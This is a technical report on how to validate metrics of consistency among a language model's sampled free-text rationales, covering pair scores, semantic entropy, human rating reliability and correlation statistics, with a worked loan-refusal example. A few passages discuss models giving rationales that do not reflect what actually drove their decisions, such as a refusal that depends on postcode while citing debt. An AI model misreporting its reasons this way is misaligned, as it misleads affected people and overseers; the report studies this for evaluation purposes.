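# Validating metrics of rationale consistency against human judgments and against each other

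## What does a rationale consistency metric measure, and what would validate it?

A large language model picks each next piece of text at random from likely continuations, so the same prompt can produce different text each time. When a model is prompted for a decision and a reason, the reason may change even if the decision stays the same. A rationale is a model's free-text explanation of its own decision, and a rationale set is a collection of rationales sampled from one model for one decision. A consistency metric is a numerical measure of how far the rationales in a set give the same reasons. Researchers developed many of these metrics on other material, mostly answers to questions, and it is unclear how well they work on explanations.

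Take a bank whose model refuses a loan. The bank runs the same application three times, and the model refuses each time, with these rationales:

- R1: Debt payments take up too much of the applicant's income.
- R2: The applicant's existing debts are high relative to earnings.
- R3: The applicant has been in the current job for only four months.

Most readers would say that R1 and R2 give the same reason in different words and that R3 gives a different one. Of the three pairs, only R1 and R2 agree.

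### From pairs to a single number

Nearly every metric works in two steps. It gives each pair of rationales a pair score, and then it combines the pair scores into a set score. The simplest way to combine them is to take the mean. For n rationales and a pair score s that runs from 0 to 1:

C = [1 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ s(rᵢ, rⱼ), summed over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j

Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, used this form for answers to paraphrased questions. They generalised an older rule by Elazar and colleagues that gave credit only when two outputs were exactly equal. The loan example has six ordered pairs. A reader scores (R1, R2) and (R2, R1) as 1 and the other four as 0, so C = 2/6 = 1/3. The exact-match rule gives 0 because no two sentences are identical. Both orders are counted because some pair scores are not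 symmetric. For example, one text can imply another without the reverse holding.

*Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which studies answers and chat responses, first averages each response's similarity to all the others, then averages those values over the whole set. The final score is the same 1/3, but the intermediate values, 1/2 each for R1 and R2 and 0 for R3, show that R3 is the response that differs from the others.

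Some metrics classify a model as consistent or inconsistent. Patwardhan, Vaidya and Kundu (2025), in *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs*, put 40 cybersecurity interview questions to several models repeatedly and compared the answers using four similarity measures. A pair of answers passes if it clears a threshold on enough of the four measures, and a model counts as consistent on a question if 80% of its pairs pass. The loan model, with one passing pair in three, fails. The result depends heavily on the thresholds, which are a matter of choice. In their results, the models all passed in at least one configuration at the low setting, and none passed at the high one.

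Semantic entropy takes a different route from pairs to a set score. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it to measure how unsure a model is about its answer. The procedure, as *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) lays it out, is to sample several outputs, sort them into clusters of equivalent meaning, and compute the entropy over the clusters. If pₖ is the share of samples in cluster k:

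H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

R1 and R2 form one cluster and R3 forms another, so the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, and H = 0.390 + 0.528 = 0.918 bits. H would be 0 if all three rationales were in one cluster and log₂ 3, about 1.585, if each were in its own. Unlike C, H is lower when the rationales are more consistent.

The original version weights each text by the probability the model assigned to it. If those probabilities, rescaled to sum to one, were 0.2 for R1, 0.2 for R2 and 0.6 for R3, the clusters would hold 0.4 and 0.6, and the entropy would rise to 0.971 bits. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, count the members of each cluster instead. Counting doesn't require the model's probabilities, so it also works on rationales from a model available only through a chat window.

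Entropy can distinguish sets of rationales that have the same mean agreement. Six rationales that fall into clusters of three, one, one and one have three agreeing pairs out of fifteen, and so do six that fall into clusters of two, two and two. C is therefore 0.2 for both sets, but their entropies are 1.79 and 1.58 bits, so the second set is more consistent by entropy. Mean agreement depends only on how many pairs agree, while entropy also depends on how many clusters there are and how evenly the samples are spread over them.

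Clustering has another problem, which matters more for rationales than for short answers. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) acknowledges that a text might belong to more than one cluster, but follows Kuhn and colleagues in assigning it to just one. This assumption is mild for a date or a name. But suppose a fourth loan rationale, R4, cites both high debts and the short time in the job. It belongs with R1 and R2 and also with R3, but the clustering has to choose one group. A pair score can give R4 partial credit with each of them.

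### What the pair score compares

Raj, Rosati and Majumdar point out that any error in the pair score becomes an error in the set score. If a metric misses the match between R1 and R2, C falls from 1/3 to 0 and the entropy rises from 0.918 to 1.585. There are five main families of pair scores.

**Word overlap.** The Jaccard index is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both together. R1 and R2, which agree, share only "the" and "applicant" (ignoring the possessive ending), or 2 words out of 17, for a score of 0.12. R1 and R3, which disagree, get nearly the same score, 0.11, because they share the same two words out of 19. Treating "debt" and "debts" as one word helps a little, raising the agreeing pair to 3 out of 16, or 0.19. ROUGE also counts shared words or word sequences. BLEU combines shared sequences of one to four words, and its standard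 form gives R1 and R2 a zero because they share no three-word sequence.

**Embedding similarity.** An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and places texts on related matters near each other. Cosine similarity compares two texts by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. BERTScore pairs each word's vector in one text with the closest one in the other text and averages the similarities. Either method should rate R1 and R2 as very similar, since "income" lies close to "earnings". But R3 would not score low either, because all three sentences concern one applicant's finances. Raj, Rosati and Majumdar point out that two outputs can be semantically similar and still be inconsistent. On their question-answering data, BERTScore stayed between 85.6 and 92.3 (out of 100) for every model and sampling method they tried, while a score based on entailment ranged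 from 4.4 to 42.5 on the same answers. Embeddings can also be used to form the clusters for an entropy score, as in *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), which groups responses by their distance in vector space.

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem with actual rationales in *PRIMEAPE*. Their benchmark contains people's written explanations for preferring one chatbot response to another, which they compared with judge models' explanations for their own verdicts on the same responses. They say it is still an open question whether two free-text rationales share reasoning, and warn that similarity measures reward shared wording instead.

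**Entailment models.** An entailment model is a classifier that labels one text as implying, contradicting or being neutral to another (the task is called natural language inference, or NLI). The usual rule counts two texts as equivalent only if each implies the other. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies the rule strictly, so two texts are not equivalent if the label is "neutral" in either direction. R1 and R2 could well fail this test, because a small debt due quickly can take up most of someone's income, while a large one spread over thirty years may not. A classifier that is strict about this difference would label the pair neutral, although a loan officer would consider them the same complaint.

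A metric can also score contradiction, but it then makes the opposite error. R1, R2 and R3 don't contradict each other, since a person can be deep in debt and new to a job, so a metric that looks only for contradictions rates the set as perfectly consistent. The distinction between different and contradictory statements matters less for factual answers, because two different birth years for one person can't both be correct, whereas two different reasons for refusing a loan are usually compatible. This is probably the clearest way that results on answers can mislead about rationales.

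**Reason matching** splits each rationale into single reasons and counts how many of them two rationales share. R1 and R2 contain one reason each and match fully if the matching step recognises the paraphrase. That step usually relies on an entailment model or a language model, so errors in that model affect the score. R4 contains two reasons, one of which it shares with R1. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared reasons by the number of distinct ones, which gives R1 and R4 a score of 1/2. The overlap coefficient divides by the size of the smaller set instead and gives 1, because everything in R1 is also in R4. A broad reason such as "The applicant is a poor risk" could match all of the loan rationales at once, so *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets each reason match at most one other.

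An **LLM judge** is a second language model that reads two rationales and decides whether they agree. Raj, Gupta and colleagues used one to compare pairs of answers before clustering them. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) uses a judge to compare a model's reason with a human rationale and return either "agreement" or "mismatch". A capable judge would presumably accept R1 and R2 as the same reason. Whether it also accepts R1 and R3 may depend on the prompt, which is in effect part of the metric. Both rationales bear on the applicant's ability to repay, so asking about "broadly the same concern" makes a yes more likely.

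### Three things that go by the name of consistency

Agreement among repeated rationales, the property in the loan example, shares its name with two others.

A rationale consistency metric can measure how closely the input features behind an answer match those behind its explanation. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) estimate how much each word of the prompt contributed to a model's answer and to its explanation, then compare the two. If "four months" in the loan application weighed most in the refusal and "debt" weighed most in the explanation, the score is low, even if the model repeats R1 word for word every time. The score can also vary between explanations of the same answer. When they sampled five explanations per multiple-choice question, the average rank correlation with the answer's features, for one model and dataset, was 0.05 for the worst explanation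 and 0.32 for the best.

Other work compares a model's words with its behaviour more directly. *Self-CTRL* (2026) counts a model as self-consistent when its description of how it generally handles a type of request predicts what it does with an actual request of that type. Mikhailov and colleagues use "self-consistency" to mean that a judge model's rationale supports its verdict.

The remaining kind of consistency is agreement with human reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues call the share of a human expert's reasons that a model recovers "Rationale Consistency", and *R-Align* (2026) uses the same phrase for a check on whether a model's rationale captures the expert's core reasoning. If the loan officer refused the application because of a forged payslip, a model that cites debt all three times is perfectly self-consistent but recovers none of the officer's reasoning.

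A valid score for agreement among rationales therefore does not show that any of them is faithful or correct. A rationale is faithful when it reflects the internal process that led to the decision. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) separates this property from consistency. The loan model's refusal might depend on the applicant's postcode even though its rationales mention debt on every run. The rationales might also mention debts that the applicant does not have.

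Several studies show that consistent output can be wrong. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave three commercial models a fixed table of gene statistics and asked each to pick twenty borderline genes. Each model returned the same list in all ten runs, but only one list matched the statistical reference. Another overlapped with it slightly (a Jaccard index of 0.14), and the third had no genes in common with it. Both papers by Raj and colleagues found no correlation between the consistency and accuracy of answers. For rationales, Mikhailov and colleagues had people read explanations by judge models whose verdicts human annotators had rejected. Readers could recover the rejected verdict from 87% of the explanations, so most were coherent even though they supported the wrong choice. This study tested whether a rationale agrees with its verdict, which is related to the property in the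 loan example but not the same, and it also shows that consistency does not guarantee correctness.

Faithfulness is harder to test than correctness. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) argues that a language model could predict a person's choice and then attach a persuasive story that doesn't track what produced the choice. Repeating the story consistently would not make it faithful. A low consistency score doesn't show that a model's rationales are unfaithful either. For example, debt and job tenure may both have contributed to a loan refusal, with the model naming only one of them each time it is sampled.

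### What would validate a metric

If consistency is separate from correctness, a consistency metric should not be validated against correctness. Wu and colleagues observe that researchers have typically evaluated such metrics by whether they predict that an output is factual. They object that consistency may help predict accuracy but is a separate property, and that metrics should be compared with human judgments of whether outputs mean the same thing. That seems right for rationales too, except that people should judge whether the reasons are the same.

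The central test is therefore whether the metric agrees with human judgments of the same pairs or sets. Researchers can measure this agreement at item level, across single decisions, or at model level, across models after averaging over many decisions. Agreement at one level does not guarantee agreement at the other. Averaging cancels much of the random error, so a metric could rank ten models correctly and still be a poor guide to whether a particular loan refusal rests on a stable reason.

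Another test is agreement with other metrics. If two metrics are supposed to measure the same thing but rank the same rationale sets differently, at least one of them does not measure it correctly. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since metrics can share a fault. For example, Jaccard and ROUGE would both wrongly score R1 and R2 as having little in common.

A metric also needs a chance baseline, which is the score it gives to rationales that have no reason to agree, such as those for unrelated decisions. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a model answered 44 documentation questions about one modelling paper in eight separate runs, and the average cosine similarity over the 28 pairs of runs was 0.664. The paper describes this as moderate consistency, but whether it is depends on what unrelated answers would have scored. The result would be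 strong against a baseline of 0.1 but close to nothing against a baseline of 0.6. Differences within one metric are easier to interpret. Answers about what data the modellers used averaged 0.750, while answers that called for an explanation varied more between runs, which suggests that rationales may vary more too.

The last requirement is that a score stay the same when something changes that doesn't affect whether the reasons agree, such as the number of samples or the wordiness of the model. Entropy may fail this requirement because its maximum is the logarithm of the sample count. Temperature, which controls how random the model's draws are, is only sometimes irrelevant. Raising it can change the reasons themselves, and if it does, a score that stays the same may be missing the change.

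### Reading the statistics

Most comparisons between a metric and people, or between two metrics, use rank correlation, which depends only on order. Spearman's rho takes the difference d between the two ranks of each item. For m items without ties:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (m(m² − 1))

Suppose people rank five rationale sets 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 from most to least consistent, and a metric ranks the same sets 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences sum to 4, so Spearman's rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Kendall's tau compares pairs. It is the number of pairs the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Here 8 of the 10 pairs match and 2 do not, so tau is 0.6. Both statistics run from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, but they can differ on the same data, as they do here. Mikhailov and colleagues report both for how well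 rankings of judge models hold up under different prompts, with averages of 0.59 for tau and 0.74 for rho.

Wu and colleagues chose Spearman's rho because their participants rated similarity on a six-point scale, and they did not want to assume a linear relation between those ratings and the metrics. However, rank correlation does not measure whether a metric's scores are at the right level. A metric that scored every rationale set between 0.90 and 0.92, in the right order, would have a perfect rho, so the floor needs a separate test. Since low entropy means high consistency, a good entropy score correlates negatively with human ratings unless someone has reversed its sign.

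For labels such as "same reason" and "different reason", the usual statistic is kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. A value of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. In the study by Mikhailov and colleagues, when two of the annotators read the same rationale and noted which preference it expressed, they agreed 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.88. The annotators and an entailment model agreed 72% of the time, with a kappa of 0.58. Both results imply that raters would agree about one third of the time by chance.

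Chance agreement can be much higher than a third. Suppose two raters each label 90% of rationale pairs "same reason", which could easily happen with a model that nearly always cites debt. If they labelled at random in those proportions, they would agree 82% of the time. An observed agreement of 90% therefore gives a kappa of only 0.44.

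## What should human judges be asked, and how far do they agree?

Wu and colleagues use human judgment as the standard for consistency because they think people's reading of a text determines what it means. For rationales, people would judge whether the reasons are the same.

Under a rival criterion, two explanations are consistent if they lead a reader to compatible predictions about the model's other answers.

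### Judging explanations by the predictions they support

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, test whether people can use a model's explanation of one answer to predict its answers to related questions. They call this counterfactual simulatability. A model answers a question and explains its answer. A language model writes follow-up questions that the explanation should bear on. A person reads the explanation and infers how the first model would answer each follow-up, or says that the explanation doesn't settle it. In one example, GPT-4 explained that a BLT is hard to find in Casablanca because people in a Muslim-majority country don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it was not.

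The test yields two scores:

precision = follow-ups where the reader's prediction matches the model's answer / follow-ups that the explanation settles

generality = 1 − mean similarity between the follow-ups that the explanation settles

Suppose R1 (debt payments take up too much income) lets a reader predict the model's decision on six out of ten follow-up loan applications, and five of those predictions are correct. Precision is 5/6, or 0.83, and the other four applications don't count. Generality is low if the six applications are nearly identical.

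Three crowdworkers, who had all passed a qualifying exam, checked this scoring by judging each follow-up. When the researchers forced a model to explain an answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the score does detect bad explanations. But the crowdworkers' agreement was only moderate on yes/no factual questions (a kappa of 0.504) and weaker on a task about which of two replies people prefer (0.265). One disputed explanation gave the lifespans of monkeys and humans to show that monkeys don't outlive people. Some annotators thought it also settled how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since the model evidently compares lifespans, but others thought it didn't.

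*Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses precision as a training goal and renames it "consistency". The method starts with a question and an explanation, such as "Can sparrows fly?" and "all birds can fly". One language model writes related questions, such as "Can penguins fly?", and another answers them in keeping with the explanation, even if the answer is false. Further training on such answers raised the average score of a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model from 66.7 to 73.3 out of 100 on the four datasets used for training, and from 76.1 to 79.4 on seven others.

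No new human raters checked those scores. A language model replaced human readers, based on the 2023 finding that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. That finding covered two tasks, neither medical, while several of the finetuning study's datasets are medical. In the study's own checks, the score was fairly stable (between 82.9 and 88.8 across 14 ways of computing it) and unrelated to explanation length.

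### Where the two criteria part

In one example from the finetuning study, the question was whether the film *Age of Ultron* came after *Winter Soldier*. Before the extra training, the model explained that *Winter Soldier* came out in 2014 and *Age of Ultron* in 2015. Afterwards it gave the same dates with the full film titles. Anyone comparing the two explanations would say they give the same reason, but the first scored 0.06 and the second 0.95. The training had changed the model's answers to related questions but barely changed its explanation. The published score therefore measures how well an explanation fits the model's behaviour, which is closer to faithfulness than to agreement between explanations.

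A predictive test could compare two explanations directly, by checking whether the predictions a reader draws from them conflict. Its results would still differ from people's judgments of whether two reasons are the same. R1 leads a reader to expect refusals for other applicants with heavy debts, and R3 (four months in the job) for other applicants who are new to their jobs. These predictions never conflict, so the pair passes although the reasons differ. A stricter test could require identical predictions, but R1 would then fail against "Debt payments take up 45% of income and the limit is 40%", which most people would probably call the same reason stated more exactly.

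Predictive scores also depend on who chooses the follow-ups. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to seven types of follow-up question, with and without its explanations. With explanations, accuracy was 84% on follow-ups that changed a quantifier (such as "all" to "some") but 40% on those that reversed an assumption in the original question. Across all types, explanations raised accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while people's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

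*Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* replaces the human reader with other models and measures whether they reach the same answer when given the same explanation. On medical calculations, shared explanations raised agreement from 25% to as much as 66%, but this included agreement on wrong answers. Fifteen people also rated how clear the explanations were and how easy they were to follow. Their ratings tended to rise with agreement between models, although the comparison covered only four ways of producing explanations.

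The predictive criterion may well be closer to what a loan applicant needs, since a rationale that misleads about other cases is of little use however often the model repeats it. But it is a poor standard for the metrics in this report, which take only the rationales as input. Nothing in the two film explanations shows how the model answers other questions, so it is fairer to test the metrics against judgments of whether the reasons are the same.

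### Same meaning or same reason?

Judges who compare rationales for sameness still need to know what kind of sameness counts. Add a fifth rationale to the loan example:

- R5: Debt payments take up too much of the applicant's income, and the applicant also moved house last month.

R1 and R5 give the same main reason for the refusal, but R5 adds a minor factor. A judge asked whether they give the same main reason should answer yes, but one asked whether they mean the same thing should answer no, because R5 makes a claim that R1 doesn't. A yes/no question about meaning therefore puts this pair in the same class as R1 and R3, which have no reason in common.

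A graded scale can separate these pairs. Wu and colleagues used six points, from 0 for "completely dissimilar" to 5 for "completely equivalent". A 1 means that the texts only share a topic, which fits R1 and R3. A 3 means that they are roughly equivalent but differ in something important, and a 4 means that only unimportant details differ. R1 and R5 could get a 3 or a 4, depending on whether the house move is important. Wu and colleagues asked raters about the texts' "underlying meanings or messages", which gives no guidance on what matters to a decision. Instructions for rationales could define a factor as important if the decision might have been different without it. A drawback of a graded scale is that anyone who wants clusters or a kappa for "same reason" has to choose a cut-off.

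Asking which rationale is better doesn't solve the problem. Chen, Zhong and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.02) between an explanation's precision and how plausible people found it, and there is no obvious reason why plausibility should correlate any better with sameness. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) criticises such preferences as opaque and coarse, and proposes rating separate attributes of a rationale instead. The equivalent for consistency would be to ask separately about the main reason, the minor factors and the wording, though it is uncertain whether people can keep these questions apart.

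### Rating a whole set at once

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested how well people judge diversity, which is roughly the opposite of consistency. Their texts were story endings, replies to Reddit comments and completions of three-word prompts, not rationales. For each task, crowdworkers wrote 100 sets of five responses with different content. They then picked one response from each set and rephrased it five times, which gave another 100 sets with varied wording but the same content. Ten other workers rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5.

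Spearman's rho between the ratings and the intended level of diversity was 0.85 for stories, 0.63 for replies and 0.78 for prompts. The figure for stories is close to the maximum, because rho can't go much above 0.87 when half the sets belong to each class and few ratings tie. A single cut-off on the average rating would have sorted 95% of the story sets correctly.

Asking about diversity of content made little difference (0.84, 0.67 and 0.75). Ratings of diversity of form should have been nearly unrelated to the two classes, since the workers had varied the wording in both, but they still correlated with them at 0.35, 0.56 and 0.40. Some of that correlation may reflect real differences, because it is hard to change content without changing form. But Tevet and Berant conclude that people do not judge separate aspects of diversity effectively. This is discouraging for rationales, because the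 judge has to ignore wording and attend to reasons.

Tevet and Berant also compared ratings of whole sets with averages of pair ratings, and found that the set ratings did better (0.81 against 0.74) at a third of the cost. However, they judged both against sampling temperature, which they believe mainly alters form, so the result is weak evidence that set ratings capture content better. Pair ratings also have advantages for validation, since they can test a pair score directly and show which rationale differs from the rest, while a set rating can only test the set score.

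In their pilot study, graduate students gave varied but badly written sets low diversity ratings, so in the main study each worker first rated the quality of one response and was then told to ignore quality when rating diversity. The same bias would make badly written rationales look more consistent than they are. Pilot participants also struggled with sets of more than ten responses. Results became stable at about 200 sets with ten ratings each.

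### Do people agree on what the reason is?

The closest evidence comes from natural language inference, where people have written explanations for their own or other people's labels. In the dataset e-SNLI, three people explain why a given label fits a pair of sentences. *LiTEx* (2025) sorts such explanations into eight kinds of reasoning, such as word meaning, missing information or knowledge of social norms. Two trained annotators who classified 201 explanations reached a kappa of 0.862. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the scheme to samples of 100 explanations from each of two other datasets and reported kappas of 0.828 for LiveNLI and 0.792 for VariErr.

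Trained readers can thus agree well on what kind of reason an explanation gives. They would probably agree less on whether two explanations give the same reason, because that judgment depends on reading both texts correctly and because the categories are broad enough to include different reasons. For example, R1 and R3 might both count as general knowledge about borrowers.

The people who write explanations differ more than the people who classify them. In *LiTEx*, the explanations for 61.2% of 1,002 items used more than one kind of reasoning, although every explanation of an item supported the same label. Hong and colleagues studied groups of four annotators who chose their own labels. When all four chose the same label, the average overlap between their kinds of reasoning was 0.76 in VariErr and 0.62 in LiveNLI, where 1 would mean identical kinds. People who agree on a decision often give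 different reasons for it, so a varied set of rationales does not necessarily mean that something is wrong with the model.

Wording is a poor guide to these differences. Two people in e-SNLI highlighted the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top", but gave different reasons. One wrote that people don't typically wear the two together, the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) found that e-SNLI explanations for "neutral" used the most varied vocabulary and those for "entailment" the least. But in *LiTEx*, the kinds of reasoning varied more for entailment, where only 22.0% of items drew a single kind, compared with 52.3% of neutral items. Judges who went by wording would wrongly conclude that reasoning varies more for neutral items.

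Researchers could also have judges write down the reason they see in each rationale, and then measure how similar their notes are. Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, study chance-corrected agreement for annotations like these, though their free text was translations. The standard measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

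α = 1 − (average distance between annotations of the same item / average distance between annotations regardless of item)

If judges' notes on the same rationale are 0.3 apart on average and notes in general are 0.4 apart, alpha is 0.25. Braylan and colleagues identify interpreting alpha and choosing a distance function as the main obstacles, and propose two measures that they found more consistent across tasks. For rationales, choosing a distance function is also circular, because measuring the distance between two notes requires a similarity metric, which is what the judges are supposed to validate. Ratings on a fixed scale avoid this problem because the distance between a 3 and a 4 doesn't depend on any text metric.

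### How rater noise limits a metric's correlation

Even a perfect metric can't correlate perfectly with noisy ratings. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between items, as opposed to random error. Error adds to the spread of the scores without adding to what they have in common, so it lowers the correlation. If the errors in the human ratings and the metric are independent, the highest correlation to expect is:

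r_max = √(reliability of human ratings × reliability of metric)

With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, the ceiling is √0.72, or about 0.85. The formula is for Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, but it is also a reasonable guide for Spearman's rho. A word-overlap metric always gives the same texts the same score, so its reliability on fixed texts is 1. An LLM judge whose verdict varies between runs is less reliable.

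Averaging over more raters raises the ceiling. If one rater has reliability r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k raters:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Doubling the number of raters in the example raises the human reliability from 0.8 to 0.89 and the ceiling from 0.85 to 0.89. The gain is larger when single raters are less reliable. Chen, Zhong and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.38 between annotators who rated the plausibility of explanations. Plausibility is a different question from sameness, but the figure gives an idea of how noisy judgments of explanations can be. Starting from 0.38:

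| Raters averaged | Reliability of the mean | Ceiling if metric reliability is 1 | Ceiling if metric reliability is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

Adding raters reduces only random error. If all of them take "same" to mean "same wording", ten raters will measure similarity of wording more reliably than one would, but they still won't measure rationale consistency.

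Wu and colleagues collected about five ratings for each distinct pair of responses, dropped the highest and lowest, and averaged the remaining three or so. Dropping the extremes protects against careless raters. When 20 participants each rated a pair of identical texts, 17 gave a 5, but the others gave a 4, a 3 and a 0. Wu and colleagues don't report how far raters agreed on the ordinary pairs, which makes the study's correlations hard to interpret. The best metric for pairs reached a correlation of 0.75. If single raters were as noisy as in the table, rater noise would limit the correlation to a maximum somewhere between 0.80 and 0.87, and could explain much of the shortfall from 1. If a single rater's reliability were 0.7, the maximum would be about 0.94 or higher, and most of the shortfall would be the metric's own error.

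## How closely do automatic metrics follow human judgments?

The correlation of 0.75 is the highest any pair score reached in the study by Wu and colleagues, and it applies to answers and chat responses. How far it extends to rationales depends on how the study obtained it.

Fifty of the prompts were questions about short stories from CoQA, a question-answering dataset, and fifty were real users' chatbot prompts from the LMSYS-Chat-1M collection. The researchers divided the 100 prompts at random among three open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. Each model answered each of its prompts ten times at its default temperature. Ten responses form 45 pairs, so the 100 prompts produced 4,500 pairs. The 2,976 participants, all in the United States, each rated five pairs from five different prompts on the six-point scale. A pair's human score is the trimmed mean of its ratings.

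Four pair scores competed: BERTScore, BLEU, ROUGE and the Universal Sentence Encoder, an embedding model. These are their Spearman correlations with the human scores:

| Model and prompts | BERTScore | BLEU | ROUGE | Universal Sentence Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, story questions | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Gemma, user prompts | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Llama, story questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
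| Llama, user prompts | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Mistral, story questions | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Mistral, user prompts | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| All pairs together | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The type of prompt matters much more than the choice of metric. For Gemma and Llama, every metric does better on story questions (0.82 to 0.91) than on user prompts (0.58 to 0.70). Wu and colleagues do not settle on a cause, though they suspect the field has concentrated too much on artificial test questions. Rationales are probably more like the responses to user prompts, since no single short text has to appear in every good rationale.

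For single responses, each scored by its average similarity to the other nine, the best metric reached 0.80. For whole sets, the Universal Sentence Encoder reached 0.81, and a method that doesn't compare texts reached 0.82. That method uses the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens (the short pieces of text it writes one at a time) and the logits, the raw scores behind those probabilities. It summarizes these values as 16 scores per response, such as the highest uncertainty at any token, and adds the scores up with weights fitted to the human ratings.

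The difference between 0.81 and 0.82 means little, because with 100 prompts a correlation of 0.81 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.73 to 0.87. The ensemble was also trained on human ratings, an advantage the Universal Sentence Encoder did not have. The ensemble's main attraction is that it doesn't need repeated samples. Its weakness for rationales is that token probabilities mix uncertainty about how to phrase a reason with uncertainty about which reason to give, and the first can occur without the second.

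### Identical responses

Many of the 4,500 pairs were never rated. The models often repeated themselves word for word, especially on short story answers, and only 756 of the 1,000 responses were distinct. Participants rated 2,938 distinct pairs. (One passage in the paper gives 756 as the number of rated pairs, but 14,880 ratings spread over 2,938 pairs come to about five each, as the design required.)

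According to the appendix, Wu and colleagues left identical pairs out of the user study after the small trial in which most people gave them a 5. Yet their methods section describes correlations over all 4,500 pairs. They don't say what human score they assigned to identical pairs, although 5 seems likely.

If so, identical pairs inflate the correlations. Any metric gives two identical texts its top score, so these pairs sit at the top of both rankings without testing whether the metric can recognise a paraphrase. Suppose that a share p of the pairs is identical, that no other pair reaches the top of either ranking, and that the correlation among the other pairs is r. Spearman's rho over all pairs is then:

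ρ = [(1 − p)² r + 3p] / [(1 − p)² + 3p]

Solving for r shows what an overall correlation of 0.75 would imply about the pairs that do test the metric:

| Share of identical pairs | Correlation among the other pairs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.66 |
| 20% | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0.29 |
| 34.7% | 0.14 |

The last row is the upper limit, where all 1,562 unrated pairs consist of identical texts. The true share is probably lower, because some unrated pairs likely repeat a pair that participants rated. If a model gives answer A five times and answer B five times, 20 of the 45 pairs are identical and the other 25 all compare A with B, so participants need to rate only one of those 25. But even with a 20% share, the headline figure would considerably overstate how well the metrics compare different texts.

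The results by model fit this explanation. Distinct pairs make up 52% of Gemma's total, 56% of Llama's and 89% of Mistral's, and Mistral has by far the lowest correlations on story questions. But Mistral also wrote longer answers, and each prompt went to only one model, so answer length or the particular prompts could be the cause instead. Identical pairs also inflate the correlations for set scores, because each one adds the same full mark to the human average and the metric's average.

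Rationales would benefit less from this effect, because a model that writes a two- or three-sentence explanation will rarely repeat it exactly unless the temperature is very low.

### Correlation across prompts and within one prompt

Even without identical texts, a correlation over pairs from many prompts can hide a failure within each prompt. Suppose the bank's model refuses three loan applications and gives three rationales for each, which makes three pairs per application:

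| Application | Human ratings of the three pairs | Metric's scores for the same pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8, 4.6, 4.4 | 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 |
| B | 3.0, 2.8, 2.6 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 |
| C | 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 |

Within each of the three applications, the metric ranks the pairs in the reverse of the correct order, so rho is −1. For all nine pairs together, the squared rank differences sum to 24, and rho is 1 − 144/720 = 0.8. The combined rho is high because the metric correctly gives higher agreement scores to the rationales for A than to those for C, and this outweighs its errors within each application.

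A simple formula connects the two levels. If b is the share of the variation that lies between prompts, and it is the same for the human ratings and the metric, then:

pooled correlation = b × (correlation between prompt averages) + (1 − b) × (correlation within prompts)

In the example b is 0.9, which gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

Wu and colleagues don't report correlations within prompts. For the Universal Sentence Encoder, they report 0.75 for pooled pairs and 0.81 for whole sets. From these figures, the formula, which is only an approximation here, gives a correlation within prompts of about 0.69 if half of the variation lies between prompts, but only about 0.21 if 90% does.

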